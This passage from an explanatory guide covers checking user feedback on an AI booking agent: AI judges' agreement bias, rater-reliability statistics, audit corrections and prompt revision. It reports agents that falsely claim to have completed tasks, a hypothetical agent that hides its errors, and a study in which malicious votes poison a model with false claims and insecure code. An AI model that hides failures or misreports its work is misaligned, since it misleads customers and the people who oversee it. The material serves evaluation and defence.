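After 30 days of such lessons, the larger agent's success rate on the exams had fallen from 23% to 4%. False approvals may not explain the whole fall, because the agent also dropped to 13% when it learned only from verified successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the agent got worse at other kinds of task. The difference is clearest on the airline tasks, where its success rate ended at 35% after learning from verified successes and 2% after learning from thanks.

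Across 97 two-week WebShop lives, the share of failures among an agent's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Excluding the lives in which the agent learned from the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. Part of the correlation is circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

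The first night gives cleaner evidence because all agents started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never received a lesson.

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in WebShop. Version 3's instructions also included an example almost identical to the loafers message, so its improvement there isn't an independent test. The WebShop agents learned little besides completing a purchase, which they did in only 19% of exam tasks before training. A large commercial model trained on thousands of examples may react very differently to a few bad ones. The τ²-bench problem doesn't depend on the model's size, though, because if the customer doesn't know that the cancellation failed, no reader can learn it from the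 customer's thanks.

### Agreement bias in AI judges

When developers can't look up an outcome, they can use an AI judge that reads the trace instead. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models and settings as judges of about 1,300 traces from agents that used websites and desktop software. The benchmarks' scripts established whether each task had succeeded. The judges recognised most successes but missed many failures, a pattern the paper calls agreement bias.

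They also propose a two-step remedy. First, the judge sees only the task and the opening screen and describes what good work would look like. Then it reads the full trace and judges it using that description. The agent's work can't influence the description because the judge writes it before seeing what the agent did.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted with the remedy | Failures caught with the remedy |
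|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

Stronger judges caught more failures, so the newest models may do better than any of these. Simpler fixes had little effect. On the web tasks, a judge that reasoned in writing caught 47% of failures. Asking it several times and taking the majority answer raised this only to 48%, because it tended to repeat the same mistake. Adding criteria written for the benchmark raised it to 53%. The bias also remained when the judge and the agent came from different model families. The judge sometimes wrote a justification for plainly flawed work.

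The remedy makes judges stricter, which isn't always an improvement. Some agents, told to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, bought the first search result. The benchmark's script counted this as a success, but the judge with the remedy rejected it because the agents had never confirmed that the product was the cheapest. The script's result is the relevant one for checking a customer's rating, though the judge's objection matters when deciding whether to trust the agent with the next purchase.

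To see what these rates would mean in practice, take the 296 thumbs up for the version of the booking agent that hides errors. Of these, 144 are false approvals. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash checks them and performs as it did in the table:

| Check | Successes kept | Failures kept | Share of kept ratings that are false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 144 | 49% |
| AI judge | 143 | 65 | 31% |
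| AI judge with the remedy | 134 | 35 | 21% |
| Looking up the reservation | 152 | 0 | 0% |

The judge might do worse than this, because the confirmation that misled the customer may mislead the judge too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found evidence of this in 9,876 customer-service traces from τ²-bench. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed to have completed something that it hadn't. Advani tried five judges with five sets of instructions, and none could reliably tell these false claims from real successes. The best result was 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The judges also rated agents that admitted a failure as more suspect than agents that falsely claimed success, so a developer who relied on such a judge would penalise the honest agent.

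False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where customers could check and change things on their own phones. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the customers' access may not explain the difference.

Advani found more of the false claims with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on word patterns in traces with known outcomes. Reviewers who looked only at the 10% of traces it ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% using the best AI judge. Half of the flagged traces would be false alarms. The classifier was also considerably less accurate when moved between airline and retail tasks, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind restored most of its accuracy. A developer could use a classifier like this to decide which sessions someone should check, but not to reject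 ratings automatically.

How well a judge appears to perform also depends on how the developer tests it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the correct versions just as often because their requests and replies were identical. A developer who tested this judge only on faulty runs could mistake its flags for detected faults. When Mohammadi gave the same model the individual steps and told it to check each one, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

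Advani's judges also read whole traces, and one set of instructions told them to go through the conversation turn by turn, but they did badly. The planted faults were probably easier to spot than real agents' mistakes. A developer can use Mohammadi's test on any checker by changing one detail in copies of correct bookings and comparing how often the checker flags the copies and the originals.

### Giving the reviewer tools

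In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges that only read a trace with judges that could also search the web or inspect the files, databases and documents an agent had left behind. They used 155 tasks and 516 traces, and scored the judges from 0 to 100 with F1, which combines the share of real successes a judge recognises with the share of its approvals that are correct.

| Judge | Reading only | With tools |
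|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the judges that only read. Judges scored higher when they could inspect more things, but reasoning for longer did not consistently help. Tools helped most with presentations, raising GPT-5-mini's score by 31 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 25. For one kind of database, the gains were only 2 and 6 points, and both judges still scored below 73. Shi and colleagues used scripts to determine the true outcomes of those database tasks. If a developer can write such a script, as for a hotel reservation, it is a better check than an AI judge with access to the database. The judge is more useful for results that no script covers, such as whether a presentation follows the user's instructions.

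Tools also help with checking facts, but not with everything. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges web search and code execution, then had them choose the better of two answers when the researchers knew which was correct.

| Task and judge's instructions | Correct choices without tools | Correct choices with tools |
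|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, short instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Difficult code, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |

On difficult maths problems, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the judge with detailed instructions did better without tools. Tools also lowered judges' accuracy by up to nine points on simple code, where they had already been right almost every time. The study used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so newer judges may need less help.

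For the factual answers, detailed instructions alone achieved most of what the search tool did, at lower cost. Improving a judge's instructions is therefore a better first step than building tools for it. The team also examined 30 cases where the judge with tools was wrong. In nine, it had chosen an unsuitable tool, such as a fact check for a question about safety. In 18, it made the same mistake without tools.

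Human reviewers need tools as well. Findeis and colleagues asked three people to judge the same factual answers without the search tool. When they chose a winner, they were right 77% of the time, less often than the best AI judges with tools. The researchers suggest that people get tired or run short of time, and mention earlier work in which an assertive tone affected how many errors people noticed. The study didn't test people with the search tool, but anyone checking the booking agent's ratings should at least have the reservation open next to the trace.

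### Who decides when the evidence conflicts

No single source should win every dispute. The hotel's system is the authority on which reservation exists, but not on what the customer wanted:

| Disputed point | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Which room, dates and price the hotel holds | The hotel's system |
| What the customer asked for | The customer's messages in the trace, or the customer if they are ambiguous |
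| Whether the agent was allowed to do what it did | A person who knows the company's rules |
| Whether the outcome check tests the right thing | A person, who then corrects the check |

Outcome checks can be wrong too. Before testing their judges, Andrade and colleagues had to repair scripts in a widely used benchmark because some misread text and others required something that wasn't part of the task. The check that required a sent email was also wrong, since the simulated user wanted only a draft. A check can also be too narrow to refute a complaint. If a customer of the booking agent complains that the room isn't wheelchair-accessible, and the check compares only the hotel, dates and price, the reviewer has to read the request to see whether the customer asked for an accessible room.

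For the original booking agent, software can check all 420 rated sessions. The check conflicts with the rating in 60 of them (20 false approvals and 40 false rejections), so a person needs to read 60 traces instead of 420. The reviewer should also read a few traces where the rating and the check agree, because both can miss the same error. For example, a customer who asked for breakfast may not notice that it is missing, and the software may not check for it.

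An AI judge can help by finding and quoting the relevant messages, but it shouldn't overrule the hotel's record. If there is no record and the customer's words don't settle the matter, the reviewer should mark the session as unresolved. The developer shouldn't rely on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down in these cases, because nobody can confirm it.

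## Measuring rater reliability and estimating the true success rate

Software could look up all 420 rated bookings, which left only 60 traces for a person to read. Many results have no record that software can look up. Checking whether a room suits a wheelchair user, for example, may take a person 15 minutes and a phone call, which is too expensive to do for 10,000 results. Developers then depend on quick judgments from reviewers, AI judges and customers. They can still estimate the success rate fairly well if they know how often each kind of rater is wrong.

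### Agreement between reviewers

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, independently read the traces of the same 100 bookings:

| | Ben: success | Ben: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: success | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Ana: failure | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

They agree on 64 + 21 = 85 bookings, or 85%. Some of this would happen even if neither of them read anything. If Ana called a random 70% of bookings successes and Ben a random 73%, they would both say "success" 0.70 × 0.73 = 51.1% of the time and both say "failure" 0.30 × 0.27 = 8.1% of the time, which makes 59.2% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

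Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.592) ÷ (1 − 0.592) = 0.63

Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. *BAIT* (2026) had two annotators check 50 news articles for cues that could trigger cognitive biases in readers. For the bandwagon effect, they agreed on 45 articles, but kappa was only 0.23. One annotator had marked the cue in three articles and the other in four, so they would be expected to agree on 87% of articles by chance. Their totals imply that they had only one marked article in common.

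The same thing happens when an agent rarely fails. Take two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the agent succeeds in 80% of sessions, their kappa is 0.53. If the agent improves to 95%, their kappa drops to 0.25, although they are as accurate as before. A developer should report percentage agreement and how often each rater chose each label alongside kappa. In *BAIT*, one annotator found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. The two had set different thresholds, which clearer guidelines might fix.

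### Why raters can agree and be wrong

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing. If both are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, they agree on the wrong answer in 4% of cases. The share is higher when the same thing misleads both of them. For example, annotators on a project one of the researchers had worked on tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

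Suppose Ana and Ben read only the closing messages from 100 typical sessions of the booking agent that hides its errors. Every message looks like a normal confirmation, so they rate all 100 sessions as successes. They agree on every session, even though 24 of the sessions failed.

AI raters can share a bias too. *NepPlural* (2026) had three AI models assign personas to comments about migration from Nepal. When the models had to choose a label for each comment, they agreed with each other, so a developer who checked only their agreement would have accepted their work. But they scored about 0.50 against human annotators' labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a native speaker scored 0.75. The models were good at choosing between personas, but they assigned personas to comments where the humans saw none.

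Human labels aren't always reliable either. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that people who judge whether a long answer is faithful to its sources tend to average over its sentences, even when the rule is that a single unsupported sentence makes the answer unfaithful. An AI judge can then agree with people more closely by overlooking the same errors. A rater checking a hotel booking would make the equivalent mistake by approving a confirmation with the right hotel, dates and price but the wrong room.

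Low agreement is still a useful warning, because at least one of the raters must be making mistakes. It doesn't show which one.

### Estimating each reviewer's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the true labels. They considered several doctors who record the same patient's history and produce different records. Their method estimates the true labels from the raters' votes, uses those labels to estimate each rater's error rates, and then uses the error rates to improve the labels.

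Suppose a third reviewer, Chloe, reads the same 100 traces as Ana and Ben:

| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sessions | Chance of success, from votes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Success | 61 | 100% | 99% |
| Success | Success | Failure | 3 | 67% | 90% |
| Success | Failure | Success | 6 | 67% | 82% |
| Failure | Success | Success | 9 | 67% | 80% |
| Failure | Failure | Success | 15 | 33% | 10% |
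| Failure | Failure | Failure | 6 | 0% | 1% |

One round works like this:

1. Start from the votes. A session with two votes out of three for success counts as two thirds of a success and one third of a failure. Added up, the 100 sessions contain 78 successes and 22 failures.
2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates. Ana accepted 67 of the 78 successes (86%) and caught 19 of the 22 failures (86%). Ben accepted 88% of successes and caught 82% of failures. Chloe accepted 97% of successes but caught only 32% of failures.
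3. Estimate the labels again. Take the 15 sessions that only Chloe accepted. For a success, multiply the success rate by the chance that each reviewer would label a success this way: 0.78 × 0.141 × 0.115 × 0.974 = 0.012. For a failure, the same calculation is 0.22 × 0.864 × 0.818 × 0.682 = 0.106. The chance of success is 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.106), or 10%.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new chances, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

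On the second pass, the estimated share of failures caught rises to 92% for Ana and 89% for Ben, and falls to 27% for Chloe. The estimated success rate drops from 78% to 77%.

The result can differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three raters choose category 1, but its estimated probability is only 11%, because category 1 is rare and the third rater seldom misses it. A rater whose labels are unrelated to the truth gets no weight. A consistently strict or lenient rater still contributes, because the method can correct for a steady bias. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to word meanings labelled by crowdworkers and got a measure of certainty for every label. Crowdsourcing the labels cost less than half as much as the usual approach with trained annotators.

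The method assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls its key assumption. In the example, Chloe looks lenient because she often disagrees with Ana and Ben. But if Ana and Ben had both misread the same cancellation policy, Chloe could be right, and the calculation would lower her estimated reliability anyway. The two cases can produce the same votes, so someone should look up a few of the disputed sessions.

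The method also needs enough raters. With two raters and yes-or-no labels, there are five unknowns (the success rate and two error rates for each rater), but the four possible combinations of labels supply only three independent numbers. Items with known answers can supply the missing information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with two AI raters, starting from 400 human labels.

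The method depends on several raters labeling the same items, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for that case. But each customer rates only their own bookings. If a customer gives a thumbs down to three bookings out of four, there is no second rating to show whether the customer is hard to please or the agent failed three times. A developer could combine the customer's rating with labels from a reviewer and an AI judge, but this would give only an average error rate across all customers. The confirmation message might also have misled all three raters.

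### Meta's test of unanimous labels

Three reviews per session cost three times as much as one, so it is useful to know where the extra reviews help most. Nie and colleagues tested this with pairs of chatbot replies from Meta's user traffic. Three annotators each chose the more engaging reply in every pair. The team trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three agreed, all labels, including contradictory ones, or one randomly chosen label per pair. One type of model scored each reply separately, and the other compared the two replies.

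The table shows how often the models predicted the annotators' choice in two test sets, one with a single random label per pair and one with only unanimous pairs:

| Training labels | Separate scores, single-label test | Separate scores, unanimous test | Direct comparison, single-label test | Direct comparison, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
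| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Training on unanimous labels improved the models that scored replies separately by 4 points on the unanimous test but not at all on the single-label test. The improvement did not show on the single-label test because many of its labels recorded one person's side of a disagreement. If annotators split two to one, a model that has correctly learned the majority's preference matches a randomly chosen label only 67% of the time. If they split evenly, every model scores 50%. A larger test set of the same kind would not remove this effect. The models that compared replies directly gained about 2 points on the single-label test and 5 to 6 on the unanimous one.

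The choice of training labels made little difference. Contradictory labels partly cancel out over many examples, and the unanimous set was smaller because it left out every disputed pair. A developer who can afford only some triple reviews should therefore use them on the test set first. The unanimous pairs were also easier, since even the untrained models did better on them, so 71% doesn't describe how the model would do on ordinary traffic.

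Engagement is a matter of taste, but Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement between raters in training as well. For the booking agent, single reviews might be enough to teach a friendlier tone but would be a poor way to teach which reservations are correct.

### Correcting ratings with an audit sample

To learn how often customers are wrong, the developer needs an audit sample, a random set of sessions whose true success someone establishes carefully. Suppose that every customer rates, so that selection bias plays no part and 65.8% of ratings are thumbs up. Staff then audit 275 random sessions by reading each request and phoning the hotel:

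| | Sessions | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 220 | 176 | 44 |
| Failed | 55 | 5 | 50 |

Customers gave a thumbs up to 80% of the successes and 9.1% of the failures. If s is the success rate, the thumbs-up share must be s × 0.80 + (1 − s) × 0.091. Solving for s gives:

s = (0.658 − 0.091) ÷ (0.80 − 0.091) = 0.567 ÷ 0.709 = 80%

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and shows that raw scores are too high for bad systems and too low for good ones. With the booking customers' error rates, the thumbs-up share changes from too high to too low once an agent's true success rate passes 31%.

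The formula corrects only rating errors. If the developer applied it to the volunteers' 42.9%, the result would be 47.6%, the success rate among the 420 sessions that volunteers rated.

Another correction uses the average difference between the ratings and the truth. In the audit, customers wrongly rejected 44 sessions and wrongly approved 5, so their ratings were too low by (44 − 5) ÷ 275, or 14.2 percentage points. Adding this to the overall share gives 65.8% + 14.2% = 80%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method with confidence intervals. The method requires no assumptions about how the signal being corrected, here the customer ratings, works. The estimate is unbiased even if the signal is biased, because the audit measures the bias and the correction removes it (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*,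 2026).

The audit alone already shows a success rate of 220 ÷ 275 = 80%, so the other customers' ratings are worth using only if they make the estimate more precise. The next table applies the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, to the booking agent. It assumes 10,000 rated sessions besides the audited ones and gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points:

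| Audited sessions | Audit alone | Rogan-Gladen formula | Average difference | Tuned average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±10.6 | ±7.8 | ±6.3 |
| 400 | ±3.9 | ±5.4 | ±4.0 | ±3.2 |
| 1,600 | ±2.0 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±1.6 |

Auditing four times as many sessions roughly halves the margin. The formula has the widest margin in every row, because dividing by 0.709 magnifies any error in the estimated rates. The plain average difference does no better than an estimate that ignores the 10,000 ratings. *PPI++* (2023) describes this weakness, which appears when the cheap signal (here, the customer ratings) is inaccurate, and introduces the tuned version to fix it. Tuning multiplies the ratings by a weight, about a half for these customers, chosen to minimise the variance. With tuning, 400 audits plus the ratings give the same margin as about 610 audits alone. Customer ratings therefore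 reduce the number of phone calls the developer has to make, but they can't replace the audit.

The number of cases to audit depends heavily on the rater and the true success rate. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 audited cases produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge there wrongly accepts 30% of failures and its raw score is also 30%, so the corrected success rate is zero. With the same judge and a raw score of 70%, their variance formula gives roughly 540 cases. They also suggest auditing a few successes and failures first, then adding more of whichever contributes most to the uncertainty. For the booking agent, the best mix is about 85% successes, so a random sample with 80% is already close.

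### When the agent changes

The Rogan-Gladen formula has one advantage to set against its wide margin. A developer can reuse the error rates for a new version without another audit, as long as customers judge successes and failures as they did before. Here are three versions of the booking agent, all corrected with the original audit:

| Version | True success rate | Thumbs up if everyone rates | Formula, old error rates | Old average difference |
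|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 65.8% | 80% | 80% |
| Improved, equally open about failures | 90% | 72.9% | 90% | 87.1% |
| Hides its errors | 76% | 78.8% | 98.3% | 93.0% |

The formula correctly measures the improved version, while the old average difference is slightly off because it depended on the original mix of successes and failures. Both corrections are badly wrong for the version that hides its errors, because they depend on customers noticing most failures, and customers now approve of 75% of them instead of 9.1%. The agent has become 4 points worse, but the formula gives an improvement of 18 points. The uncorrected share rose by less, 13 points, from 65.8% to 78.8%.

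Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal with real models. An AI judge marked answers that two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but after correction with one shared set of error rates, it appeared to be 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49 points). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. When Fiedler used separate judge error rates for each model, the formula's interval ran from Gemma trailing by 64 points to leading by 53. The tuned average difference, also with separate audits, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

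Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J before trusting any correction. For customer ratings, J is the approval rate for successes minus the approval rate for failures. It is 0.80 − 0.091 = 0.71 for the original booking agent and 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 for the one that hides its errors. With a fresh audit of 400 sessions, the formula would give the correct success rate for the second agent, 76%, but with a margin of error of about 80 points either way. Counting the successes in the same audit gives a margin of 4 points. When J is close to zero, the ratings contain almost no information about success, and the developer should use the audit alone.

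J is therefore worth measuring separately for each version, with a confidence interval. A difference in J is a reason not to use the same error rates for both versions, but using the same rates isn't necessarily safe when there is no clear difference. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ clearly between them, yet correcting both with the same error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind.

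### Careless raters

An audit also accounts for careless ratings, provided they are as common in the audited sessions as in the rest. Paid raters can be checked more directly. *Play Favorites* (2025) mixed attention checks into its annotators' work, removed people who repeatedly failed them, and had other annotators redo their labels. More experienced annotators also labelled a random sample of 210 items, and the regular annotators matched them 91% of the time on average.

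Customers won't sit through attention checks, so the developer can instead look for accounts that rate every session the same way. Such an account may belong to someone who clicks without reading, or to a satisfied customer who has never had a failed booking. The developer should therefore check whether the sessions had different outcomes before dropping the ratings.

### Malicious raters

Some people give false feedback on purpose. At Meta, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied these "trolls" in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They used 200 examples labelled by simulated users to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages. The classifier mislabelled 4% of test messages when all the users were honest, and 31% when half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

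To find the trolls, the team trained models on part of the data and compared their predictions with the remaining users' labels. They tried removing individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, removing every label from users who disagreed too often, and doing both:

| Defence | Error rate with label-reversing trolls |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% |
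| Remove both | 12% |
| Remove all false labels, with perfect knowledge | 8% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to repeat their behaviour, but removing all of a suspect's labels also threw away correct ones. Even with perfect removal, the classifier made more errors than it did with the honest data, because it had fewer examples to learn from. Lazy users who labelled at random did less harm. They led to an error rate of 16%, and the combined filter halved it.

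Every filter failed against trolls who submitted only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and marked them all safe. The error rate was 21% without a defence and 28% with the combined filter. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the models had no basis for detecting the false labels. The assumption that half the users are trolls is also extreme. When applied to feedback on an agent, this kind of filter could also discard complaints from the only customers who notice a new type of failure, because they too will disagree with the model's predictions.

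Later research suggests that having many honest users dilutes an attack less than one might hope. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with an ordinary account, who can only write prompts and vote on replies, could teach a language model false claims that other users would then see. The team simulated the votes and trained open models with seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

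When 10% of the 2,000 training examples were malicious, the model chose false claims about invented creatures on up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at standard benchmarks would have missed the attack.

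The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It mostly relied on what it had learned earlier, and false claims appeared in 16% of answers only when half of 10,000 examples were malicious. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions with just 200 malicious examples. The model could already write the insecure pattern, so the votes only had to make it more common. A second training method had smaller effects, with false claims in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

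Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences, but they call for developers to audit and clean feedback before training. They also contacted major providers before publishing. Their results suggest limiting the number of training examples from any one account, though an attacker with many accounts could get around this. Checking the content of highly rated replies is harder to evade. If twenty customers give a thumbs up to the claim that a hotel offers free cancellation, the developer can check the hotel's terms before training on the claim.

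## Turning checked comments into changes to a prompt

Once a reviewer has confirmed that a comment is fair and accurate, the developer has to decide what to change. Many complaints have causes that no instruction can fix, and an instruction written for one customer applies to everyone. A careful revision has six steps:

1. Group the checked comments by cause, and count customers as well as comments.
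2. Set aside wishes that concern only one customer.
3. Trace each remaining group to the prompt, the stored information, the search that retrieves it, a tool or the model.
4. If the prompt is at fault, write the smallest change that should fix it. Note in advance which cases should change and which shouldn't.
5. Run the old and new prompts on the cases customers complained about and on cases that worked before.
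6. Keep the change only if the complaints improve and the other cases hold steady.

### Finding the cause

The same bad answer can have several causes. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes how to tell these causes apart in an assistant that answers questions from users of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers. The assistant searches the laboratory's documentation and writes an answer from the passages it finds. For each bad answer, a diagnostic system checks whether those passages contained enough information. If they didn't, it searches all the documentation. If the information is there, the assistant's search needs fixing. Otherwise, someone has to write the missing page.

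The system checks for tool failures first, because an outage can otherwise look like a bad answer. It then checks for specific prompt faults, such as failing to ask for a detail the assistant needed. It attributes the failure to the model only if the passages were sufficient. It never treats a low quality score as proof of a prompt fault, because the score doesn't distinguish a poor instruction from one the model didn't follow.

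After revisions, the system's diagnoses matched those of human experts in 123 of 150 cases. Nearly one in five differed, so a developer should read some traces before acting on a diagnosis.

For the original booking agent, suppose a reviewer has traced all 200 thumbs down on failed bookings:

| Cause | Complaints | What the traces show | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 58 | The hotel's system timed out and the room went to someone else | Fix the connection |
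| Prompt | 46 | The agent confirmed the arrival date but not the length of stay | Edit the prompt |
| Stored information | 38 | The file of hotel terms listed a rate as refundable after the hotel had changed it | Update the file |
| Search | 24 | The file was right, but the search returned another hotel's terms | Fix the search |
| Model | 22 | The agent had the right instructions and information but chose the wrong room | Change or retrain the model |
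| Unknown | 12 | The records don't settle it | None yet |

Only 46 of the 200 complaints require a new instruction. Telling the agent to "always check that the rate is refundable" wouldn't help the 38 customers affected by the outdated file, because the agent would check the same file.

### NVIDIA's repairs

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used ratings to repair an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees. A model called a router sends each question to one of seven specialised parts of the system, such as one for company policies. Another step rewrites the question before the search.

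In three months, employees gave 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. The team traced 26 of the thumbs down to the router. For example, it had sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part of the system that handles public holidays. The team also read 250 of the complaints and found 10 rewriting errors. In one, the system had expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". The team estimated that routing and rewriting errors together accounted for about 8.5% of the complaints, and classed the remaining 91.5% as "other".

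The team fixed both faults by training smaller models rather than editing prompts. They used an AI judge to find more routing errors, but only 32 of the 140 cases it flagged were real errors. They added the 32 corrections to 729 existing examples. There were also 729 thumbs up, so the team apparently assumed that the router had been right whenever an employee liked the answer.

| Router | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
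|---|---|---|
| Original model, 70 billion parameters | 96% | 0.26 |
| Small model, 8 billion parameters, untrained | 14% | 0.08 |
| Small model with prompt-tuning | 86% | 0.08 |
| Small model with fine-tuning | 96% | 0.08 |

Prompt-tuning, which changes only the model's input, produced most of the gain, and fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, produced the rest. The final router was faster and cheaper to run than the original, but no more accurate.

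Rewriting accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5% on artificial questions that a language model had generated from four of the complaints. Shukla and colleagues show two complaints that the new models resolved, but they give no figures on whether employees' ratings improved.

### One customer's wish or everyone's problem

A fair comment can still be a bad basis for a general instruction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. An instruction to make all pasta recipes vegan would not suit later users who want cheese.

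The researchers had a language model decide whether each complaint or correction would improve the answer for another user with the same question. They told it to keep comments about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information, and to drop those about taste or personal circumstance. It kept 47.9% of the comments from real conversations. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of its decisions considered 86.1% right and 7.3% wrong, and couldn't judge the rest.

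For the booking agent, "I always want a high floor" belongs in the customer's profile, while "you booked one night instead of two" describes a fault that could affect anyone. The filter processes one comment at a time, though, so it would drop "make the confirmation shorter" even if a third of customers wrote it. The developer should count the dropped requests and consider making the most common ones the default.

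### The missing night

One of the 46 complaints about the prompt reads "Asked for two nights, got one". In the trace, the customer typed "two nights from 15 June". Version 23 of the prompt contains this line:

"Before paying, repeat the date and the price to the customer."

The agent repeated 15 June and the price. It then sent the hotel an arrival date without a departure date, and the hotel's system defaulted to one night. The customer in BK-05230 lost a night to the same fault but gave a thumbs up.

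The developer reads 26 of the 46 complaints while writing the new instruction and keeps the other 20 for testing. The test also includes 60 bookings that version 23 got right, made by customers who described their stay in different ways. A stored conversation has no answer to a question the agent didn't ask the first time, so a person or a language model has to play the customer, using the original request.

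The developer's first attempt, version 24, replaces the line with:

"Before paying, ask the customer for the arrival and departure dates, repeat both with the price, and send both to the hotel."

This fixes nearly all the complaints. But the agent now also asks customers who have already given their dates, and some of them leave without booking. Version 25 keeps the useful part:

"Before paying, work out the arrival and departure dates from what the customer has said, repeat both with the price, and send both to the hotel. Ask only if the customer has given neither a departure date nor a number of nights."

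| Prompt | Complaints now booked correctly, of 20 | Earlier successes still booked correctly, of 60 | Needless questions in those 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 23, run again | 2 | 59 | 1 |
| Version 24 | 19 | 52 | 47 |
| Version 25 | 18 | 59 | 2 |

A developer who tested only the complaints would choose version 24, because it fixes one more of them than version 25 does. But version 25 keeps seven more of the earlier successes. The developer could also make the booking tool reject any request without a departure date, which would catch the error even when the model doesn't follow the instruction.

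The fix is worth some effort. Customers gave a thumbs down to one in ten failed bookings, so 46 complaints suggest about 460 such failures in 10,000 sessions. The true number is probably higher, because a missing night is easy to overlook.

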